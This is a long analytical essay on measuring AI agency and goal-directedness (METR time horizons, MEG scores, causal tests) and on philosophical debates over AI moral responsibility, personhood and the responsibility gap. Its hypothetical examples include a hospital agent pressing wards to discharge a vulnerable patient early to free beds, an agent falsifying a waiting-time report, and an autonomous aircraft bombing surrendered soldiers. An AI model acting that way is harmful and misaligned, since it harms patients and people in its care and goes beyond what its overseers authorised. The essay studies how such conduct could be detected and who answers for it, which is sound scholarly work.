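The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low.

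By then the test was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment in November, and its title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

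The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

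A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has a predicted one-in-two chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. METR explicitly says that this is not how long the agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show that the hospital can safely hand over any 12-hour job. Besides the even odds of failure, the test tasks are tidier than real work, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

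Time horizons show what agents can do when nobody restrains them. The operator decides how much freedom an agent gets at work, and this can be measured from the operator's logs. Suppose that in one month the bed-finding agent makes 400 reservations, 380 of them without approval, and staff reverse eight. Another hospital might use the same agent but require approval for all 400. The agent is equally capable in both hospitals, but the first has handed over 95% of the decisions and the second none. The eight reversals are harder to interpret, since a low number could mean that the agent is usually right or that the staff have stopped checking.

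### Scoring goal-directedness

A system that can act without approval may or may not be pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the intentional stance with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. Roughly, MEG is how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

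Suppose the bed-finding agent has to choose each night which of two wards to message first. Exactly one has a free bed, and the records show which. The agent picks the right ward on 90% of nights, whichever ward that is.

The calculation begins with a goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. Here we can assign +1 to reaching the ward with the bed and −1 to reaching the other ward.

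Next we need a prediction of how something with this goal would behave. It would be unfair to assume that it never makes mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of predictions, one for each level of success. At each level they choose the behaviour that is as random as it can be while still succeeding that often, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal. For our choice between two wards, this gives

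P(right ward) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. If β is 0, the formula describes a coin flip. As β grows, the probability of picking the right ward approaches 1, and it reaches 90% when β is about 1.1.

The last step is to score the predictions. We take the value of β that predicts the agent best, average the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent actually did, and subtract the same average for a coin flip:

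MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(actual choice) − log₂ ½]

With β at 1.1, the prediction gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened on nine nights in ten and 0.1 to what happened on the tenth. The average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Giving each outcome a probability of 0.5 yields −1. The difference is 0.53 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

| How often the agent picks the right ward | Best value of β | MEG in bits |
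|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80% case using the example of a mouse looking for cheese and get 0.19. They use natural logarithms, so this equals 0.28 bits.

The score measures evidence. Choosing the right ward on all ten nights scores 10 bits, which means the supposed goal predicted the agent's choices 1,024 times better than coin-flipping did. More decisions, or more options in each decision, allow higher totals. A bed-finding agent that chose among four wards could score 2 bits a night. So a higher total doesn't show that one system is more goal-directed than another unless both faced the same decisions.

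MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, which matters because the choice of +1 and −1 was arbitrary. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If the hospital ran the triage system without showing anyone its rankings, the system would score zero for getting patients treated, no matter how good the rankings were.

The bottom two rows of the table are correct, though they may look wrong. An agent that picks the wrong ward every night gets the full 1 bit because its choices are as far from random as those of an agent that always picks the right one. The same applies to the triage system. If two equally sick patients arrive together and it places the one with unusual symptoms second nine times out of ten, it scores 0.53 bits against the goal of seeing such patients first. A system that places them first nine times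 out of ten gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give harmful consistency a minus sign, but even then the score would not show that the system aims to delay anyone. It probably learned from examples in which unusual symptoms were rarely urgent.

### Easy goals and subgoals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent tries to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The more often they made the agent act at random, the closer its score came to zero. In a second experiment, they made the goal easier by accepting up to four squares instead of one. The score for the real goal dropped, because success at something easy is weak evidence of trying. For the same reason, we learn little about the bed-finding agent on a night when almost every ward has room.

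In that experiment MacDermott and colleagues also measured the agent's goal-directedness without specifying its goal. The algorithm tries many utility functions and keeps the one with the highest score. This score stayed high as the task got easier, because the agent always went to the nearest acceptable square, and a narrow goal of reaching that square predicted its movements better than its real goal did. An investigator who searched for the bed-finding agent's goal in the same way might conclude that it was trying to fill one ward, when it was only taking the closest bed.

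Subgoals create a related problem. Suppose the agent can speed up admissions only by freeing beds. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such a case the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards free beds as towards admissions. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether freeing beds is its final goal or only a means of speeding up admissions. This makes the method better for identifying a system's short-run goals than for finding the reasons behind them.

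In practice, the method also requires an environment where researchers can try out different behaviours, so records of past conduct are not enough, and the computation may become unmanageable for large systems. Language-model agents are a further complication because their goals change with their instructions. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the variables the goal covers, so that the test measures whether the agent brings about whatever it was told to.

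### The causal test

A score computed under one set of conditions may not hold under another. MacDermott and colleagues describe a different approach, in which Kenton and colleagues look at how a system's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on its situation. The idea is that a system with a goal would act differently if its actions had different effects.

Suppose a software update reverses the reservation command, so that it releases a bed instead of holding one. An agent that is trying to get beds will stop using the command once it notices. Now suppose the hospital reverses the triage queue and calls the patients at the bottom first. The triage system would still put patients with crushing chest pain at the top, even though that position now does them the most harm. If the developer had trained it only to match past urgency scores, even retraining it the same way would make no difference,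 because the training does not use what happens to patients after the ranking. The triage system fails the causal test for the goal of getting sick patients treated, although it would have had a respectable MEG score for that goal before the reversal.

The test has to give the system a chance to find out about the change. A bed manager who didn't know about the update would keep pressing the same button, but that wouldn't show that she had no goals. MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the approach for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for requiring someone to first label each variable as either part of what happens or part of the mechanism that makes it happen. They still think interventions might help separate real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

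### Looking for goals inside the model

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They compare the probability that optimising for a randomly chosen reward would produce a system's behaviour with the probability that choosing behaviour at random would produce it. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, estimates the ratio of the two. In small artificial worlds, the behaviours it rated as more goal-directed tended to keep more future states within reach and to stay put less often.

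Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to a language model, Llama 2. They trained some copies with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with feedback on a single random token in each passage, hoping that sparse feedback would resemble the pursuit of a distant goal. A classifier could tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the two groups. The amount of feedback therefore has a detectable effect on internal activity, but the experiment didn't test whether sparse feedback resembles the pursuit of a distant goal, so the effect may have nothing to do with goals.

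*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) also proposes measuring and adjusting agency through a model's internal representations. It divides agency into three parts: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how long it persists with a goal. Regulators could then limit agency in particular fields, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

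### Does the score depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a system fits the model an observer chose to describe it.

Their main argument concerns the choice of goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the bed-finding agent might be trying to find any free bed, find the nearest free bed, or improve a figure in the monthly report on waiting times. On most nights, all three of the agent's possible goals lead to the same message to the same ward, so they get about the same score.

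MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables also matters. If the goal refers to the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because it is perfectly directed towards doing whatever it does. They conclude that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. If we leave out the variable the system is really steering, its score may be misleadingly low.

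Moving the boundary of the system can change the result just as much. Suppose the bed-finding software picks the right ward on 80% of nights, and the night manager catches every mistake and redirects the message. The software alone scores 0.28 bits, but the software and the manager together score 1 bit. Reporting the combined score as the software's own would credit the software with the manager's work.

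Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially. The same problem would arise if two hospital departments each had their own bed-finding agent. This seriously limits the present method, but a quantity that is hard to compute may still be real. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

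They also use an experiment to argue against looking inside models. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This does little to undermine Xu and Rivera, who examined activity instead of weights and asked how a model had been trained, not which goal it had. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal.

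The argument about the choice of goal is much stronger, but it proves less than the title suggests. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to a passing train, but its speed relative to the road is still a fact that a court can use. Likewise, once we specify a goal, a set of variables and a boundary, everyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same MEG score. The objection shows that we can't say the bed-finding agent has a goal-directedness of 0.53 without specifying these things, but we can still say that it scores 0.53 for finding free beds, measured over certain nights and without the manager's corrections.

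Observers can also distinguish between rival goals by creating situations where those goals would lead to different actions. If the nearest ward is full and a distant one is empty, an agent whose goal is to find any bed will message the distant ward. If moving a patient would worsen the monthly report without shortening anyone's wait, we can see whether the agent moves him. No finite number of tests will exclude every possible goal, but the same is true when we try to work out what another person wants.

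Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a compromise of this kind. They accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. They themselves recommend watching systems interact in realistic simulations, which avoids attributing goals. They concede that a simulation based on how people use agents today may not resemble how people use them later.

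### What a high score would show about responsibility

A high MEG score for a harmful outcome would show that the system's choices consistently made that outcome either more or less likely. It would not show that the system understood the outcome, knew that it was wrong or could have responded to a reason against it, because the calculation includes none of these. For example, a chess program that always finds the only winning move gets the highest possible score for winning, but people don't blame it for defeating an opponent.

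We can also use the measurement to judge what the people involved knew or could have known. Suppose the developer had tested the bed-finding agent and found that it reliably freed beds by pressing wards to discharge patients early. The developer could then hardly claim that an unsafe early discharge was unforeseeable. If the developer could easily have run the test but chose not to, its ignorance would be much like the hospital's when it skipped the local test of the triage system.

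Autonomy ratings help us judge whether someone meets the control condition for blame. If the agent operated at level 3 and discussed its plan with the manager, she had a chance to object before a patient went home too soon. If it operated at level 5, she could only switch it off, and we should ask who set it up that way. We cannot tell from the level whether she had enough time or information to intervene.

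A low score for goal-directedness does not excuse anyone involved with the system. The developer's silence about the flaw in the triage system would be just as wrong if the system had no goals.

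## Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

A moral agent is a being that can itself be morally responsible for what it does. According to Brey (2014), definitions of the term tend to emphasise that a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect it to meet moral standards, and that it must answer for the consequences of its actions.

### Significance, judgement and control

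The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for holding an agent morally responsible, as part of a theory about companies and other groups. The agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options morally, and have the control needed to choose between them. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies these conditions to language models.

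Suppose the hospital's bed-finding agent urges a ward to send an elderly patient home before noon. Her record, which the agent has read, shows that she lives alone and can't yet climb stairs. The ward agrees, and she falls that evening.

The agent faced a morally significant choice, since it could have looked for a bed elsewhere. But Dai points out that a model choosing one piece of text at a time could be responsible only for single outputs, not for a pattern across thousands of them. If such agents in forty hospitals pressed slightly harder when a patient had no family to object, there might be no single choice to blame.

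The agent also had the evidence, but it is harder to say whether it had the understanding. Dai describes a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored in the range of a graduate student on a psychological test of moral development. The bed-finding agent could probably explain very well why the patient should have stayed but, as with its apparent beliefs about beds, we can't tell from its performance alone what it understands.

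Dai's objection about control is that a system may write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. This fairly described most chatbots in 2024, but not the bed-finding agent, which could have held back its message to the ward. It is unclear whether this agent's moral judgement has any influence on which messages it sends.

### Why a correct judgement is not enough

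If the bed manager asked the agent whether it is wrong to press for the discharge of a patient who can't cope at home, it would almost certainly say yes. This shows only that the model gives the right answer when asked, and nobody asks when it messages the ward during a search for beds. Its training may have rewarded it for thoughtful answers to such questions but for freeing beds during a search.

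So the agent may never have assessed its message morally, may have made an assessment that had no effect on what it did, or may have weighed the danger and decided that the bed mattered more. Its judgement played a part in the action only in the third case.

The hospital could investigate by replaying the morning with one fact changed, so that the patient's daughter lives with her. If the agent presses for discharge only in this version, the danger to the patient affects its choice. A harder test would check whether it also avoids harming such patients in ways nobody has mentioned, such as cancelling a home visit to free a nurse. Passing both tests would be good evidence that its judgements guide its actions, though a system that had learned which facts attract complaints might also pass.

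A single failure would not prove that an AI system cannot be morally responsible. People often do what they know is wrong, and we blame them because they could have acted on what they knew. Responsibility depends on having that capacity, and a transcript of good answers is not enough to establish that a system has it.

### The argument from consciousness

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms act like zombies in some ways, and that neither can be a moral agent.

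1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about it and understand what it means to harm someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care and understand in this way.
4. AI systems feel nothing.
5. Therefore AI systems are not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like, so on Véliz's view the person's discomfort is not a reason for it to help, and it is only following an instruction. The argument draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally.

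Véliz admits that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but nobody can prove it about rocks either, so she puts the burden of proof on those who think that machines feel, which seems fair. Her claim that moral understanding requires feeling is easier to doubt. She allows that people who have never given birth can sympathise with the pain of childbirth, because they know other pains. But some wrongs have little to do with pain. If the agent falsified the monthly report on waiting times, one could see why that was wrong by understanding what reports are for.

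Véliz also discusses psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can talk about moral arguments but lack guilt and sympathy. Their case is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will be a moral agent. It suggests that moral agency requires concern for other people, but leaves open whether that concern has to be felt. It can't show that moral agency requires sentience, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain.

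Søvik (2022), in *How a non‑conscious robot could be an agent*, calls people who require inner states "standardists" and people who look only at behaviour and reactions "functionalists". A functionalist would say that a system acts for moral reasons if it notices harm, changes its plans accordingly and responds to criticism. Véliz replies that a programmed system can only follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a robot with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children until someone added an exception, and it would always need more exceptions. This objection is strong against hand-written rules but weaker against language models, which learn from examples and handle the vaccination case without difficulty.

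Véliz's more important worry, which resembles Rehak's, is that the people responsible for the harm will escape blame and so have less reason to be careful. That would be bad, but it is not evidence that the functionalists are wrong. The argument from consciousness depends on whether a being can care about others without feeling anything, and neither side has settled that.

### The argument from history

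In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä note that when a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, engineers promise it for the next generation. They therefore assume a robot that has all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the way the robot acquired these capacities might still prevent it from being responsible.

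1. A morally responsible agent must govern itself by values that are authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentic if an outside process imposed it and the agent cannot get rid of it.
3. Every robot has some values of this kind, and they shape whatever else it learns.
4. Therefore robots are not responsible for actions that are rooted in those values.

The requirement of authenticity comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who tells a story about two colleagues. Ann loves philosophy and works twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now enjoys working all day and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way.

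Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like Beth. The ability to learn doesn't change this, because a robot without an objective would do nothing, not even learn. Its designers have to supply one, such as a reward function, which is a formula that scores the robot's behaviour during training.

People don't choose the source of their aims either, but Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of shaping matters, and that engineering a robot is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also agree with Mele that compulsion need not come from an agent, in which case inborn drives such as hunger are compelled too. If these drives don't stop people from becoming responsible adults, a built-in objective doesn't automatically disqualify a robot from being responsible.

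A better defence uses one of Hakli and Mäkelä's own examples, a mercenary who gets his values from a tyrannical father, comes to regret the killing and becomes a peace activist. People can revise much of what others instil in them, and perhaps robots can't. But this defence depends on what robots can do, and Hakli and Mäkelä had already granted that robots can reflect on their values and adopt better ones.

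Today's language models also differ from Beth in that some of their values are easy to shed. The reward function is used to train the bed-finding agent, which doesn't consult it afterwards. Training gives the agent a set of tendencies, some of which a user can change with a paragraph of instructions. But this means that other people decide when the agent sheds those values, which is also a reason to doubt that they are its own.

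Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Such an agent would be much harder to build under some theories than others. The argument seems right. How a system got its values is a reason to look closely at whoever chose them, but it does not show that no artificial agent could be responsible.

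### The argument from punishment

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper about autonomous weapons that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. Hakli and Mäkelä summarise his reasoning in these steps.

1. Holding someone responsible requires that we could at least conceivably punish or reward them.
2. Punishment requires a being that can suffer.
3. Robots cannot suffer.
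4. Therefore we cannot hold robots responsible.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would be blamed for something outside his control. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* defends a broader argument that praise and censure also make sense only for beings that can have experiences such as pride and shame. Véliz calls locking a robot in a cell "mere staging", since losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

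Sparrow requires only that punishment be conceivable, so a murderer who dies before his arrest is not a counterexample, because he could have gone to prison. Véliz's remark about freedom raises a more serious difficulty. A person who felt no pain could still hate being in prison, so an offender need not feel pain to be punished, but must value something they can lose. The argument from consciousness was already about whether an AI system values anything, so the argument from punishment adds less than it first appears to.

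Retraining is closer to repair than to punishment in that it works whether or not the system accepts that it did wrong. One might still call it a kind of punishment, and one that changes behaviour more reliably than prison does. Dai allows that improving a model meets the aim of shaping its future behaviour, but only trivially, and asks what there would be to correct if a model worked exactly as intended and still did harm.

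Even if AI systems could suffer, it would still be unclear what to punish. When a person does wrong, we know whom to punish because she has one body and usually remembers what she did. But the model behind the bed-finding agent may be running in forty hospitals at once, and the session that sent the message may have ended hours ago. Deleting this hospital's copy would leave the others unchanged, while retraining the model would also alter thirty-nine agents that had harmed nobody.

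### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid these disputes by leaving minds out of the definition. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they hold that something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features that we choose to observe. The bed-finding agent adapts if we observe its messages, because it approaches the wards differently after a refusal, but not if we observe only the numbers inside the model, which stay the same all night.

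Morality is then a threshold on those features. For example, the hospital could record how many hours after a doctor approves a discharge the agent first requests it, and set the threshold at zero. By this measure, an agent is morally good if it always waits for approval and morally evil if it once asks an hour early.

"Evil" is a strange word for a system that may not know the threshold exists. But the definition lets the hospital identify the agent as the source of a wrong, and change or withdraw it, without first deciding whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that such an agent is morally responsible. Véliz reports that they call it "accountable" because it is the source of something good or bad, and say that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. She objects that we can't identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as responsible.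 The dispute is partly about words, because what Floridi and Sanders call accountability is close to causal responsibility, which nearly everyone agrees an AI system can have.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, goes further and argues that a robot that reliably followed moral rules could be morally responsible. The argument depends on the functionalist view of moral reasons that Véliz rejects.

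### The comparison with corporations

Many people already hold companies responsible, even though companies have no minds of their own in the ordinary sense. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible.

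Holding an AI system morally responsible requires more than a wish to blame someone, since a hurricane doesn't become responsible because nobody else is. List argues that a well-organised company meets the conditions for responsibility. Its ethics committee and compliance department can judge what is permissible, and outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back. Pettit calls such an entity "conversable". If something made of people and procedures can meet these conditions, List sees no reason in principle why something made of electronics could not, though he did not think existing AI systems did.

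The hospital and its bed-finding agent differ in ways that matter for this argument.

| | The hospital | The bed-finding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can understand a moral objection | Its managers and staff | The model itself, if anything can |
| Who carries out a decision | Staff, who can refuse | Software, often with no person in between |
| What a fine takes | Money from the hospital's budget | Nothing, unless someone has given the agent funds |
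| Who feels the loss | People who work there or depend on it | Perhaps nobody |

List considers the objection that a company responds to reasons only because its members do. He replies that different mechanisms could produce the same ability, so an AI system would just need a different mechanism. That is possible, but every company that responds to moral reasons has conscious people in it. Companies are therefore not an example of moral agency without consciousness, and comparing AI systems to them does not answer Véliz's argument.

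Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that companies are responsible in their own right, because a company's members create it for a purpose and control everything it does. They concede that this reasoning doesn't fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control. List also contrasts companies with AI systems, but argues that an AI system's actions may be even less reducible to people's actions than a company's are. People are parts of a company but only causes of an AI system, much as parents are causes of their adult children. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, conclude that the differences between companies and AI systems make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI.

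List would permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible and are backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring responsibility to a representative works only if there is an independent reason to hold that party responsible. The reply is persuasive for the bed-finding agent, because the hospital can forbid it to request a discharge without a doctor's approval, and test that it complies, before anyone knows how to make it a moral agent.

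### Personhood as a practical tool

A legislature could give AI systems duties without deciding whether they deserve blame. In 2017 a European Parliament report, which List quotes, recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* develops the idea by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would have to show that it is conscious.

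Its main precedent is maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody defends the ship and settles the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay the victim. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

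The comparison with a ship is weaker for the software than for the funds. A ship is valuable and hard to replace, so arresting it puts pressure on the owner and selling it raises money. Someone may have copied the software already, and the court's copy might fetch very little.

The bed-finding agent has a known developer and a known operator, so its victims don't need another defendant, and adding one could harm them. Suppose the law made the agent solely liable, the developer gave it a fund of £100,000, and the patient's fall cost her £400,000. She would be £300,000 short, and the companies that profited from the agent would owe her nothing more. Personhood would then protect those companies much as Véliz fears. A legislature could avoid this by letting victims claim against the agent as well as its developer and operator.

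*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* presents its proposal as most useful for agents that have no owner or whose owner can't be found. Even in these cases the rules would need care, because developers who could escape liability by giving up ownership would have a reason to release agents without owners.

The paper also holds that moral personhood, like legal personhood, is a status that communities confer, with no deeper fact behind it. By the paper's own test, a distinction is worth keeping if it makes a practical difference, and the distinction between moral and legal personhood does. A court can make a ship pay by declaring it liable. But when we blame someone, we usually hope she will see what she did wrong, and no declaration can give a ship or a piece of software the ability to do that.

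## The responsibility gap: the argument and the replies

If nobody can properly blame an AI system, any blame for the harm it does has to fall on people. According to the responsibility-gap argument, sometimes no person deserves it either. Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and much of the later debate extends his argument or attacks one of its premises.

### Machines that learn in use

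Matthias begins with the rule for ordinary machines, that the operator is responsible unless the machine departs from its specification. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society treats this as an accident and absorbs the cost.

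Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

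The argument can take this form:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. When a machine learns in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. So neither of them is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for that harm.

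Matthias takes the fourth step for granted. Keshet, who denies that language models have intentions of their own, argues for it in their case.

The second premise needs the most support, and Matthias finds it in the history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so she can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning by trial and error after installation, it may change after the test, and it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias doesn't think supervision solves this, because people want such machines most where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one to keep up.

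Today's systems don't quite fit the premise. The triage system need not learn anything after the hospital installs it, and the model behind the bed-finding agent stays the same all night. But *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that gaps can also arise without learning, because a system is opaque or because many people and organisations contribute to what it does. The premise can therefore drop learning in use and require only that nobody can work out in advance how the system will treat every patient.

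### Sparrow's killer robot

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for blame one by one. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) calls this the classic statement of the argument.

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an AI system bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

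The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. Sparrow adds that a system able to choose for itself may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

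Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts that a shell may miss its target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for a weapon that is merely inaccurate, but less fair the more the weapon selects its own targets, because the commander then answers for decisions she did not control. The remaining candidate is the weapon itself, which Sparrow excludes because nobody can punish it.

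Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be blamed themselves.

This comparison weakens his argument. We blame almost no one more than a commander who arms children and sends them into a village, partly because he can't control them. Sven Nyholm, who sees machine agency as a collaboration that people lead, has a similar example in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible for having started and supervised it. Nyholm thinks that people who start, supervise and can stop or update a machine are in the adult's position. On his view, a real responsibility gap would require something like a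 robot that appeared on the battlefield from nowhere.

Nyholm is right that somebody is nearly always in charge. But the adult in his example wants the bank robbed, whereas the hospital wanted the sickest patients seen first. The hospital is more like a father who asks his son to rake the leaves, and the boy then swings the rake into a passer-by. We would question the father, but before blaming him we would want to know whether the boy had done anything like it before.

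### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has it. On his definition, there is a responsibility gap when three conditions hold:

1. A system that can act, but cannot be morally responsible, does something.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. A human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

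Himmelreich also gives a sufficient condition for control. A person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, across all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who launches an autonomous drone controls whether there is a *risk* that it bombs the wrong people, because that risk exists only if she launches it, even though she does not control which column of soldiers it bombs.

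The same distinction applies to the hospital. Suppose that 40 patients a year arrive with heart attacks that have unusual symptoms, and that the triage system has a 5% chance of ranking each of them dangerously low. Nobody can predict which patients it will get wrong. But the chance that it gets at least one wrong during the year is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Managers who knew these figures could hardly claim to be surprised by such an error. Matthias argues in a footnote that this kind of knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because a statistic about how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. He is right that it is no guarantee, but responsibility doesn't require one. A bus company that runs its whole fleet on worn tyres cannot tell which bus will crash, but we would still blame it for the crash.

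But the managers control only the risk that the software adds or shifts from some patients to others, because patients also wait too long when nurses rank them by hand.

Defenders of the gap can reply that foresight has to be reasonably specific. Everyone knows that a complex machine might do some harm somewhere, and if knowing that were enough, its maker would be responsible for everything it did. This reply rules out the vaguest foresight, but it doesn't work for all of Matthias's examples. The makers of the robot pet may not have foreseen the galloping, but they could easily have foreseen that a robot running around a flat might hit a child.

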